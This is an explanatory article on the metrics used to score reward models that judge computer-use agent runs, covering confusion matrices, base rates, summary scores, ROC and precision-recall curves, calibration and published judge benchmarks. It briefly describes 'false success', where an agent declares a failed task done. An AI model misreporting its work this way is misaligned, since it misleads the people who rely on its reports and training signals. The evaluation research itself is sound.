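# Metrics for reward models that classify agent runs as successful or failed

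## What the reward model decides and how its verdicts are counted

A reward model for agents takes the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and returns a verdict of success or failure. The agents are programs built around a language model that operate software for a user, clicking, typing and running commands until they declare the task finished or run out of steps. Developers use the verdicts to train agents, to sort good attempts from bad ones and to estimate how often an agent succeeds. The verdicts are sometimes wrong, so researchers compare them with human labels and report accuracy, precision, recall and a few related ratios. Each ratio measures something different about the same set of verdicts, so a reward model can do well on one and badly on another. Much of the published work concerns computer-use agents, which work through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

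### A run and its judge

*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 53 wrong verdicts from one reward model. In one case, an agent on an Ubuntu desktop was told to "enlarge the text on my screen" and magnified the whole screen. The run failed because Ubuntu has a separate setting for text size, but the reward model classified it as successful.

The record of such an attempt is a *run*; most papers write *trajectory*. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, step $i$ consists of a screenshot $o_i$, the agent's stated reasoning $r_i$ and the action $a_i$ it then took. The user's instruction comes before the first step, and one last screenshot shows the screen after the final action. Each action is very small. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, an action can be a click at pixel (300, 540) or a string of typed text. The agent ends the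 run with a special action, DONE, or with FAIL if it decides that the task is impossible. DONE is only the agent's claim that it completed the task, and a failed run with such a claim is a *false success*.

The reward model, or *judge*, is usually a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. It rarely gets the full record of a run. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its judges the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The evaluator prompt in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) supplies the task and the last five images. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction and a video of the screen. It leaves out the agent's reasoning and actions, so the judge cannot rely on the agent's own account. *SEAgent* (2025) gives its judge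 screenshots from the whole run, arguing that the final state alone is not enough evidence. These choices limit which errors a judge can detect. If the agent deleted the wrong file at step 3 of 40, the last five screenshots will probably not show it.

"Success" also needs a definition. The human annotators in Lin and colleagues' study required that the final state match the instruction and that the agent cause no side effects that someone would have to repair, though stray clicks on the desktop were allowed. Sun and colleagues added a stricter rule that an answer the agent did not obtain or verify through the environment is a failure even if it is correct. Under one published judging prompt, the model must fail any run that completed the task midway and then undid it. The *gold label*, the reference verdict against which researchers score a judge, therefore depends on the rules that define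 success, and a judge prompted with different rules will be marked wrong on runs that it interpreted correctly.

One remedy is to write down what counts as success for each task. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), the judge takes the instruction, a selected part of the run and an explicit criterion, and outputs 0 or 1. The criterion is derived from the instruction before judging starts. For the Ubuntu task, the criterion might be "the text-size setting is larger than before", which magnifying the screen would not satisfy.

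Some judges compute a graded score before they give a verdict. The judge in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates a run on seven scales from 0 to 100, combines the ratings into one number and compares it with a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the judge stricter. Whether or not a judge computes a score, the metrics count its final yes or no.

### Rule-based verifiers

The older way of deciding whether a run succeeded is a *rule-based verifier*, a hand-written script that checks the final state or answer of one particular task. In OSWorld, each script has a getter function, which fetches the relevant item from the machine, such as a spreadsheet file or the browser's cookies, and an evaluator function, which compares that item with what the task requires. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the script fetches the cookie data and checks whether any from Amazon remain.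 The research organisation Epoch AI notes that a model is not penalised for reaching the target state by an unintended route.

A script can also read things that never appear on screen. In another case from Lin and colleagues, an agent had to compress an image to under 600KB in GIMP, an image editor, and did so. No screenshot showed the file size, so the judge had no evidence of the success, but a script would read the size from the disk.

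Evaluation scripts take a lot of work to write. Xie and colleagues needed 134 evaluation functions for their 369 tasks and spent about two person-hours per task writing and checking the evaluation. Wan and colleagues list three further problems. Rules cannot enumerate every valid answer, and they don't work at all for an instruction like "draw a picture". They also need a separate parser for each application, which may break with the next version. Finally, stored answers can become outdated, for instance when a task asks for a company's CEO and the company appoints a new one. Sun and colleagues add that scripts cannot evaluate archived runs, because there is no longer a live machine to inspect.

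Scripts can also be wrong. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, describes more than 300 fixes to tasks, scripts and infrastructure. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone, but the old check could fail a correct run because of that choice. A separate review, Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, put the share of tasks with serious errors at about 10%, including scripts that were too strict and scripts that were too lax. Script outputs are therefore fallible verdicts, and using them as gold labels requires justification.

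### Whole runs and single steps

A verdict on the whole run does not show where the mistake occurred, so some judges also label each step. Researchers call models that judge the run *outcome* reward models and models that judge the steps *process* reward models.

Lin and colleagues call a step correct if it raises the probability that the run will succeed:

$$p(\text{success} \mid o_{i+1}, a_i) > p(\text{success} \mid o_i)$$

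A step that lowers the probability is incorrect, and one that leaves it unchanged is redundant. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a real desktop, so human annotators estimate them by eye. The team labelled only 346 steps that looked decisive, and largely skipped redundant ones because people find them hard to identify reliably. The labelled steps include bad ones in successful runs, where the agent later recovered, and good ones in failed runs. For their benchmark, CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues collected a human label for every executed step, 5,634 in all, and a verdict on each of 278 runs.

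The two levels need separate scores. A judge may be right that a run failed and wrong about where.

### The four cells

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 runs, of which 400 (40%) truly succeeded. That share is the *base rate*. Each verdict falls into one of four cells in a table called the *confusion matrix*. The counts below are invented.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
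| **Judge accepts** | 360 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 450 |
| **Judge rejects** | 40 false negatives (FN) | 510 true negatives (TN) | 550 |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The magnified screen on Ubuntu is a false positive. So is a run in which an agent had to strike through a line of text and the judge overlooked that it had missed the last few characters. Lin and colleagues describe a false negative in which an agent correctly set a comma as the decimal separator. The judge first wrote that the setting was correct, but went on at length and reversed its conclusion.

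All the basic metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | In words | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | of all verdicts, the share that are right | (TP + TN) / all runs | 870/1,000 = 87% |
| Precision | of the runs the judge accepts, the share that truly succeeded | TP / (TP + FP) | 360/450 = 80% |
| Recall | of the runs that truly succeeded, the share the judge accepts | TP / (TP + FN) | 360/400 = 90% |
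| Fail recall | of the runs that truly failed, the share the judge rejects | TN / (TN + FP) | 510/600 = 85% |
| False positive rate | of the runs that truly failed, the share the judge accepts | FP / (FP + TN) | 90/600 = 15% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | of the runs the judge rejects, the share that truly failed | TN / (TN + FN) | 510/550 ≈ 92.7% |

Names vary between papers. Sun and colleagues use the term "fail recall" and call plain recall "success recall". Lin and colleagues call fail recall "specificity", the term used in statistics. The false positive rate is one minus fail recall, so readers can calculate either from the other.

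The denominators of these metrics are easy to confuse. Recall, fail recall and the false positive rate divide by a column total, which is the number of runs that truly succeeded or truly failed. Precision and NPV divide by a row total, which is the number of runs the judge accepted or rejected. The 90 wrongly accepted runs are 15% of the failures but 20% of the acceptances, so someone who takes a 15% false positive rate to mean that 15% of the accepted runs are bad has divided by the wrong total. The difference can be much larger than this because precision and NPV change with the base rate.

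### Which class is positive

Either success or failure can be the positive class. A researcher who builds a detector of failed runs would naturally call failure positive. The 510 correct rejections then become true positives, and the 40 successes that the judge rejected become false positives. This raises precision from 80% to 92.7% (510/550), although the judge, the runs and the accuracy have not changed. Recall becomes 85% (510/600). These new precision and recall values are the same as the earlier NPV and fail recall.

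The F1 score also depends on which class is treated as positive. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so the formula does not include true negatives. This judge has an F1 of 84.7% when success is the positive class and 88.7% when failure is.

SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* uses both conventions on one page. The positive class is task success for whole runs, but for steps it is an error, meaning a step that the human annotator labelled bad. Precision on runs is therefore the share of accepted runs that succeeded, while precision on steps is the share of flagged steps that were mistakes, so comparing the two columns doesn't show whether steps are harder to judge than runs. A false positive is a lenient mistake on runs, where a failure is accepted, and a harsh one on steps, where a sound action is marked as wrong.

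The switch makes sense because only about 500 of the roughly 5,000 step labels in CUAStepBench are errors. A judge that calls every step correct would be about 90% accurate. If correct steps were the positive class, its precision would also be about 90%, its recall 100% and its F1 about 95%, even though it caught no errors. With errors as the positive class, its recall would be zero, so users can see that it misses every error. Making the rare class positive is sensible, provided that the report says so next to the number.

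### Three uses for a verdict

To filter runs for fine-tuning, a developer lets an agent attempt many tasks, keeps the runs that the judge accepts and trains a model to imitate them. In the example, the developer would keep 450 runs, 90 of which failed, and discard 40 successful ones. Precision is the share of kept runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that were kept. Lin and colleagues prioritize precision because a developer can generate more runs to replace the discarded ones.

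*Reward in reinforcement learning.* The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. If the judge accepts two runs out of eight, the average is 0.25, so the two accepted runs are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below. In GRPO, the method that Wan and colleagues use, every step of a run gets the same credit or blame, and a group in which all eight runs earn the same reward provides no training signal. Wrongly accepting a run therefore reinforces everything the agent did in it, including the mistake. Rejections also affect what the agent learns, which is why Lin and colleagues report both precision and NPV, the share of zero rewards that went to runs that had actually failed.

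*Measuring or releasing an agent's work.* The simplest estimate of an agent's success rate is the share of runs that the judge accepts. In the example, this estimate is 45%, while the true rate is 40%, because the 90 false acceptances outnumber the 40 false rejections. A company could also use the verdicts to release work, sending accepted results straight to the customer and rejected ones to a human reviewer. One in five of the results the customer receives would then be a failure, and 40 of the 550 runs sent to the reviewer would not have needed review.

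## What follows from the definitions alone

The base rate, recall and fail recall determine every ratio in the confusion matrix. Recall and fail recall describe the judge, while the base rate depends on the tasks and the agent that attempted them. Accuracy and precision depend on all three, so they can differ between test sets even for the same judge.

### When the base rate changes

Write $b$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $S$ for fail recall. A share $b$ of the runs succeeded, and the judge is right about $R$ of those. The other $1-b$ failed, and the judge is right about $S$ of those. Accuracy $A$ is therefore

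$$A = bR + (1-b)S$$

Accuracy is a weighted mean of recall and fail recall, with the base rate as the weight on recall, so it always lies between the two (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Performance metrics in machine learning*). The judge in the earlier example, with 90% recall and 85% fail recall, had an accuracy of 87% at a base rate of 40%. Its accuracy would be 85.5% at a base rate of 10% and 89% at 80%.

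Precision $P$ comes from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability that the judge accepts a successful run into the probability that an accepted run succeeded. Accepted successes make up $bR$ of all runs and accepted failures make up $(1-b)(1-S)$, so

$$P = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)(1-S)}$$

The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{R}{1-S}$$

A judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by $R/(1-S)$, where $R$ is recall and $S$ is fail recall. For a judge with 90% recall and 90% fail recall, that factor is 9. If one run in ten succeeds, the odds before judging are 1 to 9, so an accepted run has a 50% chance of having succeeded.

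The table follows this judge through four sets of 1,000 runs.

| Base rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accuracy | Precision | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 90% | 32.1% | 99.4% |

Accuracy is the average of recall and fail recall, weighted by the shares of successes and failures, so it stays at 90% only because both are 90% here. Precision falls with the base rate because the judge sees more failures and wrongly accepts a tenth of them. At a base rate of 5%, 950 of 1,000 runs are failures, and the judge accepts 95 of them along with only 45 successes. NPV rises as the base rate falls. When 80% of runs succeed, almost a third of the rejected runs are successes.

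*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a smaller version of the same effect. Its example classifier has 60% recall and 60% fail recall on two sets of 20 items. Precision is 60% on the set with ten positives and 33% on the set with five, while accuracy is 60% on both. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, precision drops from 0.889 at a base rate of 0.5 to 0.008 at a base rate of 0.001, with recall and fail recall held fixed.

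The formula can also be used to find the fail recall a judge needs to reach a given precision. Suppose a developer wants 90% precision on a set of 1,000 runs, of which 10% succeed. With recall still at 90%, the judge can accept only 10 of the 900 failures instead of 90, so fail recall has to rise from 90% to about 98.9%.

Recall and fail recall are calculated without the base rate, so they transfer to new data better than precision does. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, uses this to predict precision on new, unlabelled data. The predicted precision is recall × base rate / share accepted, where the base rate is estimated and the share accepted comes from running the classifier on the new data. One cannot predict new recall from old precision in the same way. The prediction assumes that recall stays the same on the new data, so Opitz calls it an idealised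 approximation. A new agent might, for example, fail in ways that the judge detects less often.

### Poor judges with one good number

A judge that rejects every run labels every failure correctly but never finds a success. At a base rate of 10% it scores 90% accuracy, the same as the useful judge in the table above, and at 5% it scores 95%, which is higher than the useful judge. Stanford NLP's textbook on information retrieval describes the extreme case, document search, where normally over 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to a query, so a search engine that returned nothing would be almost perfectly accurate.

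Accuracy is still the usual choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to search conference papers for the metrics they report on two-class problems. Accuracy appeared in about 56% of relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. No other metric reached 25% at either.

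A judge can just as easily score well on precision alone or recall alone. Each judge below classifies 1,000 runs and scores well on exactly one of the three metrics.

| Judge | Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a single run, which failed | 10% | **89.9%** | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts a single run, which succeeded | 80% | 20.1% | **100%** | 0.1% |
| Accepts every run | 10% | 10% | 10% | **100%** |

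(The first judge accepts one run because precision is undefined for a judge that accepts none.)

High accuracy, precision and recall don't show that a judge can detect failed runs. Like the judge that called every CUAStepBench step correct, a judge that accepts every run scores at least 90% on all three when 90% of runs succeed. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, work through nearly the same case with 91 positives and 9 negatives. Their classifier labels 90 of the positives correctly and none of the negatives, which gives 90% accuracy, 91% precision and 99% recall.

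The fault is nonetheless visible in the three numbers, because together they determine the base rate and fail recall.

### Why the three metrics belong together

Dividing each cell of the confusion matrix by the number of runs gives four proportions that add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. Two metrics can't determine three unknowns, but a four-step proof shows that accuracy, precision and recall together can.

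1. The successes that the judge accepts make up $bR$ of all runs.
2. These are a share $P$ of everything it accepts, so it accepts $bR/P$ of all runs. The false positives are the difference, $bR/P - bR$.
3. The false negatives are the successes that it missed, $b(1-R)$.
4. Accuracy is 1 minus both kinds of error:

$$A = 1 - b(1-R) - bR\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right) = 1 - b\left[1 + R\left(\frac{1}{P}-2\right)\right]$$

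Solving for the base rate gives

$$b = \frac{1-A}{1 + R(1/P - 2)}$$

Steps 1 to 3 then give three cells, and the true negatives are what is left over.

For the judge with 87% accuracy, 80% precision and 90% recall, the denominator is 1 + 0.9 × (1.25 − 2) = 0.325. The base rate is 0.13/0.325 = 40%, as it should be. For a judge with 90% accuracy, 90% precision and 100% recall, the denominator is 1/9 and the base rate is 90%. False positives make up 10% of all runs, and only 10% of runs failed, so the judge accepted every failure and its fail recall is zero. A reader can apply the same steps to a published table that omits the base rate.

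Any two of the metrics are compatible with very different judges:

| Reported | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 90%, precision 90% | base rate 18%, recall 50%, fail recall 98.8% | base rate 90%, recall 100%, fail recall 0% |
| Accuracy 90%, recall 90% | base rate 50%, precision 90%, fail recall 90% | base rate 10%, precision 50%, fail recall 90% |
| Precision 90%, recall 90% | base rate 10%, accuracy 98%, fail recall 98.9% | base rate 90%, accuracy 82%, fail recall 10% |

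The last row matters most in practice because many people treat precision and recall as a complete description of a judge. A judge with 90% precision and 90% recall may catch nearly all failures or only one in ten.

Rearranging the identity also explains why the judge that rejects everything was so hard to beat:

$$A = (1-b) + bR\left(2-\frac{1}{P}\right)$$

The term $1-b$ is the accuracy of rejecting every run. The rest of the formula is positive only when precision is above 50%. Below that, the judge accepts more failures than successes, so it is less accurate than rejecting every run. This was true of the 90% judge at a base rate of 5%, where its precision was 32%.

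The formula for $b$ fails in three cases. If the judge is perfect, $A$, $P$ and $R$ are all 1, the formula becomes 0/0, and the set could have any base rate. If the judge accepts nothing, precision is undefined, but accuracy equals $1-b$, so a reader who knows that nothing was accepted can still find the base rate. If the judge's acceptances are all wrong, precision and recall are both zero, and the three metrics do not determine the confusion matrix.

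The base rate is also hard to recover when a judge is nearly perfect. With few errors, the numerator and denominator of the formula are both small, so rounding the metrics can change the result a great deal. For a judge with 99% on all three metrics, the formula gives a base rate of 50%, but if those metrics were rounded to whole percentages, the base rate could be anywhere from about 17% to over 99%. One more decimal place narrows this to between 45% and 55%. Rounding matters less for the judge with 87%, 80% and 90% because it makes more errors, and whole percentages already place its base rate between 37% and 43%.

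Other sets of three metrics, such as precision, recall and the false positive rate, can also be used to reconstruct the confusion matrix. Researchers use such reconstructions to find mistakes in papers. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes a method that treats rounding as a margin of uncertainty around each score and checks whether any confusion matrix could have produced all the scores. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) describes an attempt to reconstruct the matrix behind 2,456 results. For 823 of them, about a third, the papers reported too little to check.

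### Summary scores

People who rank judges usually want a single number. Five common metrics combine the cells into one in different ways. In the table, $q$ is the share of runs the judge accepts.

| Score | Formula | What it leaves out | Moves with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | true negatives | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | (R + S) / 2 | the base rate, and so precision | no |
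| Youden's J | R + S − 1 | the same as balanced accuracy | no |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | whether false positives or false negatives dominate | yes |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − c) / (1 − c), where c = bq + (1−b)(1−q) | whether false positives or false negatives dominate | yes |

Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two metrics always rank judges in the same order. J also equals recall minus the false positive rate, so it is 0 for a judge that accepts successes and failures at the same rate, which would make the judge useless as a source of training rewards.

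MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the verdicts and the gold labels, each coded as 0 or 1. Kappa starts from accuracy and subtracts $c$, the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same number of runs at random. Both average 0 for a judge that guesses. MCC is 0/0 for a judge that always gives the same verdict, and Chicco and Jurman set it to 0 by replacing the empty cells with a tiny number and letting that number shrink toward 0.

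Here are the five scores for the judge with 90% recall and 90% fail recall.

| Base rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

F1 keeps falling as successes get rarer. MCC and kappa peak near the middle and fall off on both sides. The reason is clearest for MCC, which a little algebra turns into

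$$\text{MCC} = J\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{q(1-q)}}$$

At a base rate of 10%, this judge accepts 18% of runs, almost twice as many as succeeded, and the square root is 0.78. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* explains that MCC is also the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of J and *markedness*, which is precision plus NPV minus 1. Unlike J, MCC therefore includes how far one can trust a verdict on this particular set of runs.

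### The dispute over a single best score

Chicco and Jurman believe all scientific communities should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1. They argue mainly that MCC is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. In their example with 91 positives and 9 negatives, F1 is 0.95 and MCC is −0.03. They also trained five classifiers on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. Accuracy and F1 ranked a nearest-neighbour method first, with 92% recall but 52% fail recall. MCC ranked gradient boosting first, with 85% recall and 69% fail recall.

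This is a good case against accuracy and F1, but a weaker one for MCC in particular, because gradient boosting also scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 77% to 72%. A later paper, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021), argues for MCC over balanced accuracy, J and markedness. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) extends the argument to ROC AUC, a curve-based score described below.

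Foody (2023) argues in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that these claims go too far. MCC changes with the base rate, so a difference between two published values may come from the test sets. He also shows by simulation that errors in the gold labels can give a fairly high MCC to a classifier no better than chance. But he finds that such errors also make recall, fail recall and J depend on the base rate, so the second objection is not a reason to switch to J.

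In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using balanced accuracy to evaluate language models that act as judges. They want a metric that doesn't depend on the base rate, doesn't change when the two classes swap names and gives both classes equal importance. Their more basic reason is that a judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference between two models' success rates. If one model succeeds 10 points more often than another and the judge has a J of 0.6, the judge's verdicts will show a gap of only 6 points on average.

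One simulation made 100,000 choices among three judges, counting as best the judge that ranked five models most accurately. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes), 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing, which is probably not true of the judges anyone would shortlist. The result also applies only to ranking models.

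Which judge is better can depend on its purpose. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 examples, of which 200 are positive. Judge A accepts 50 positives and 20 negatives, while Judge B accepts 40 positives and no negatives. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%, and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. A developer who wants clean runs for fine-tuning would surely choose B, because its precision is 100% and A's is 71%. Collot and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision.

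Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal total weight, so an error on the rarer class counts for more. It divides missed successes by the number of successes and false acceptances by the number of failures. When failures are eleven times as common, one missed success lowers the score as much as eleven false acceptances. The same paper compares another pair of judges on 1,000 examples, where 8.3% are safety violations and a violation is the positive class. The judge with the higher balanced accuracy catches 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms, or four more false alarms per extra violation caught. That tradeoff may be acceptable to a safety team but not to someone else. The other judge has the higher accuracy, because accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally.

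Opitz's comparison is the most systematic of these works. He checks each metric for five properties, including whether it stays the same when the base rate changes and whether guessing gets a known score. Balanced accuracy, which he calls macro recall, has all five. MCC and kappa lack several. For example, an extra error can sometimes raise their scores. This hardly matters with only two classes, where MCC doesn't have the problem and kappa has it only for judges that are worse than chance.

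Even so, Opitz doesn't name a best metric. He thinks no perfect metric can exist, because reducing a matrix to one number always loses information. He suggests reporting accuracy and balanced accuracy together, plus the recall of each class if there are few classes. This seems right for judges of agent runs, since the matrix has three free numbers and a summary score keeps at most one. Balanced accuracy is a sensible default for comparing judges across test sets, but a developer can't use it alone to work out how many of the accepted runs are bad. Opitz also surveyed 42 papers that set up shared classification tasks, and 74% gave no reason for their metric or merely called it standard.

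### Curves for judges that give a score

All of this assumes that the judge gives each run a fixed yes or no. A judge that gives each run a score, which a threshold then turns into a yes or no, has a separate confusion matrix at each threshold. For example, the reward model in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) outputs an estimated probability that a coding agent solved the problem.

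Suppose a judge scores ten runs from 0 to 100. The four successes get 95, 80, 70 and 40, and the six failures get 75, 50, 30, 20, 10 and 5. The table shows three thresholds. Its last column repeats the calculation with ten copies of each failure, which lowers the base rate from 40% to about 6%.

| Accept at or above | Recall | False positive rate | Youden's J | Precision, 6 failures | Precision, 60 failures |
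|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 75% | 17% | 0.58 | 75% | 23% |
| 35 | 100% | 33% | 0.67 | 67% | 17% |

A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and J is a point's vertical distance above it. The area under the curve, or ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. In the example, the success scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the area is 0.875. Replacing each failure with ten copies multiplies both counts by ten, so the area stays the same.

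A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall, and it shifts with the base rate. Its baseline is the base rate, because a judge that accepts runs at random has precision equal to the base rate. An area under the curve of 0.4 is no better than guessing on the first set and far above guessing on the second.

Two points on a ROC curve can be joined with a straight line, because a judge can reach any point on that line by switching at random between the two thresholds. On a precision-recall curve, a straight line can overstate precision. In the table, the middle row is exactly halfway between the other two in both recall and false positive rate. With 60 failures, its precision is 23%, but a straight line between 100% and 17% would give 58%.

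Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that the precision-recall curve is more informative than the ROC curve when positives are rare. They re-analysed programs that search for microRNA genes, using a set of 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. RNAmicro had the best ROC AUC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had the best precision-recall area, 0.106, with a lower ROC AUC of 0.772. A reader who saw only the ROC curves could have expected far more reliable predictions than any of these programs gave.

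McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the precision-recall area is not generally the better metric for imbalanced data, contrary to a popular version of this advice. It can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common, which for agent runs would be the easy tasks. McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million papers and found that the claim often appeared without a citation or was attributed to papers that don't argue for it.

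The ROC curve shows how well a judge separates successes from failures, and it can be compared across sets with different base rates. The precision-recall curve shows the precision and recall a user would get by accepting runs from one particular set. The area under either curve doesn't measure how the judge performs at the threshold someone will use.

### Calibration

Both curves depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't measure whether a judge is *calibrated*. A judge is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of success, so that about 80% of the runs with a score of 0.8 succeeded. Replacing every score with its square root could make a calibrated judge uncalibrated, but both curves would stay the same.

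Baygin and colleagues illustrate the difference with three sets of predicted probabilities that share a ROC AUC of 0.825 but have calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. The slope measures how much the true log-odds of a positive outcome increase for each unit increase in the predicted log-odds, and 1 is ideal. A slope of 0.52 means the predictions are overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0 and 1, while a slope of 2.08 means they are not extreme enough.

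The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Runs are grouped into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between the mean score and the share of successes in each bin, weighted by the number of runs in the bin. Zero is best, but the result depends on the choice of bins.

Whether calibration matters depends on how the score is used. To pick the best of several attempts at a task, a developer only needs the best attempt to get the top score. In reinforcement learning, the score itself can be the reward, so its size also matters. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model for coding agents, argues that even a reward model that picks the top run well also needs a high AUC and a low calibration error to give stable training signals.

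Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the judge is calibrated on a set where 40% of runs succeed. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which is six times the starting odds of 2 to 3. In the set with 60 failures for every 4 successes, the starting odds are 1 to 15, and six times that is 6 to 15. Only 29% of the runs that the judge scores at 0.8 in this set have succeeded, although it separates good runs from bad ones as well as before.

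## Judges scored against human labels

To calculate any of these ratios, researchers need runs with gold labels they trust. The benchmarks below mostly use labels from people who read each run. They report different ratios, and the choice of ratio often determines which judge ranks highest.

### Precision first

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of these benchmarks, contains 1,302 runs in which four language models attempted 351 tasks in a web browser, from online shopping to updating schedules in office software. Six specialists in web agents read the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and recorded whether each run's agent succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. On a subset that a second specialist also labelled, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

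Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, each a language model plus a way of showing it the run. Some judges saw the final screenshot and others saw the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its elements. They used precision as the primary metric, with recall and F1 secondary, because they were considering using judges to filter runs for fine-tuning.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
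| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| NNetNav (Llama 3.3, summaries of page changes) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| Rule-based verifiers, for comparison | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |

No judge reached 70% precision. This means that at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed, which is very different from being wrong about 30% of all runs. The difference can be worked out from the base rate, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give as 356 successes in 1,302 runs, or 27%. In 1,000 such runs, the GPT-4o judge would accept about 227 successes and 98 failures. Those 98 are 30% of the accepted runs, 10% of all runs and 13.5% of the failures. The judge's accuracy would be about 86%. (These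 figures are approximate because Lù and colleagues set aside 196 runs for development, and the base rate among the rest may differ a little.)

The rule-based verifiers would have almost the same accuracy, about 85%, but would accept too few runs rather than too many. They would accept only 182 of the 1,000 runs, although 273 succeeded. Lù and colleagues conclude that rule-based verification underreports what web agents can do.

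Precision and recall can also look respectable for a rule based only on how the run ended. In 595 of the 1,302 runs the agent stopped by itself, and 312 of those succeeded. In the other 707 it hit the step limit, and only 44 succeeded. Accepting every run in which the agent stopped by itself would give 52% precision, 88% recall and an F1 of 66%, and the NNetNav judge did no better.

### Counting the rejected runs

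Neither precision nor recall counts the failures that a judge correctly rejects. *SEAgent* extended judge evaluation to 339 desktop tasks from OSWorld and reported negative predictive value (NPV), the share of rejected runs that actually failed, alongside precision. NPV matters for *SEAgent*'s training method, which pushes the agent away from actions that the judge identifies as causing a failure, so a wrong rejection can teach the agent to avoid a useful action. The gold labels for the desktop runs came from OSWorld's scripts, so they include any mistakes those scripts make.

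*CUARewardBench* has human labels for 272 desktop runs by seven agent models, also on OSWorld tasks. Of these runs, 139 succeeded. Lin and colleagues deliberately balanced successes against failures, and they dropped tasks that no agent solved or that at least eight of the ten agent configurations solved. The agents solve between 26% and 51% of OSWorld tasks, so a judge would probably have lower precision on their unselected runs than on this benchmark.

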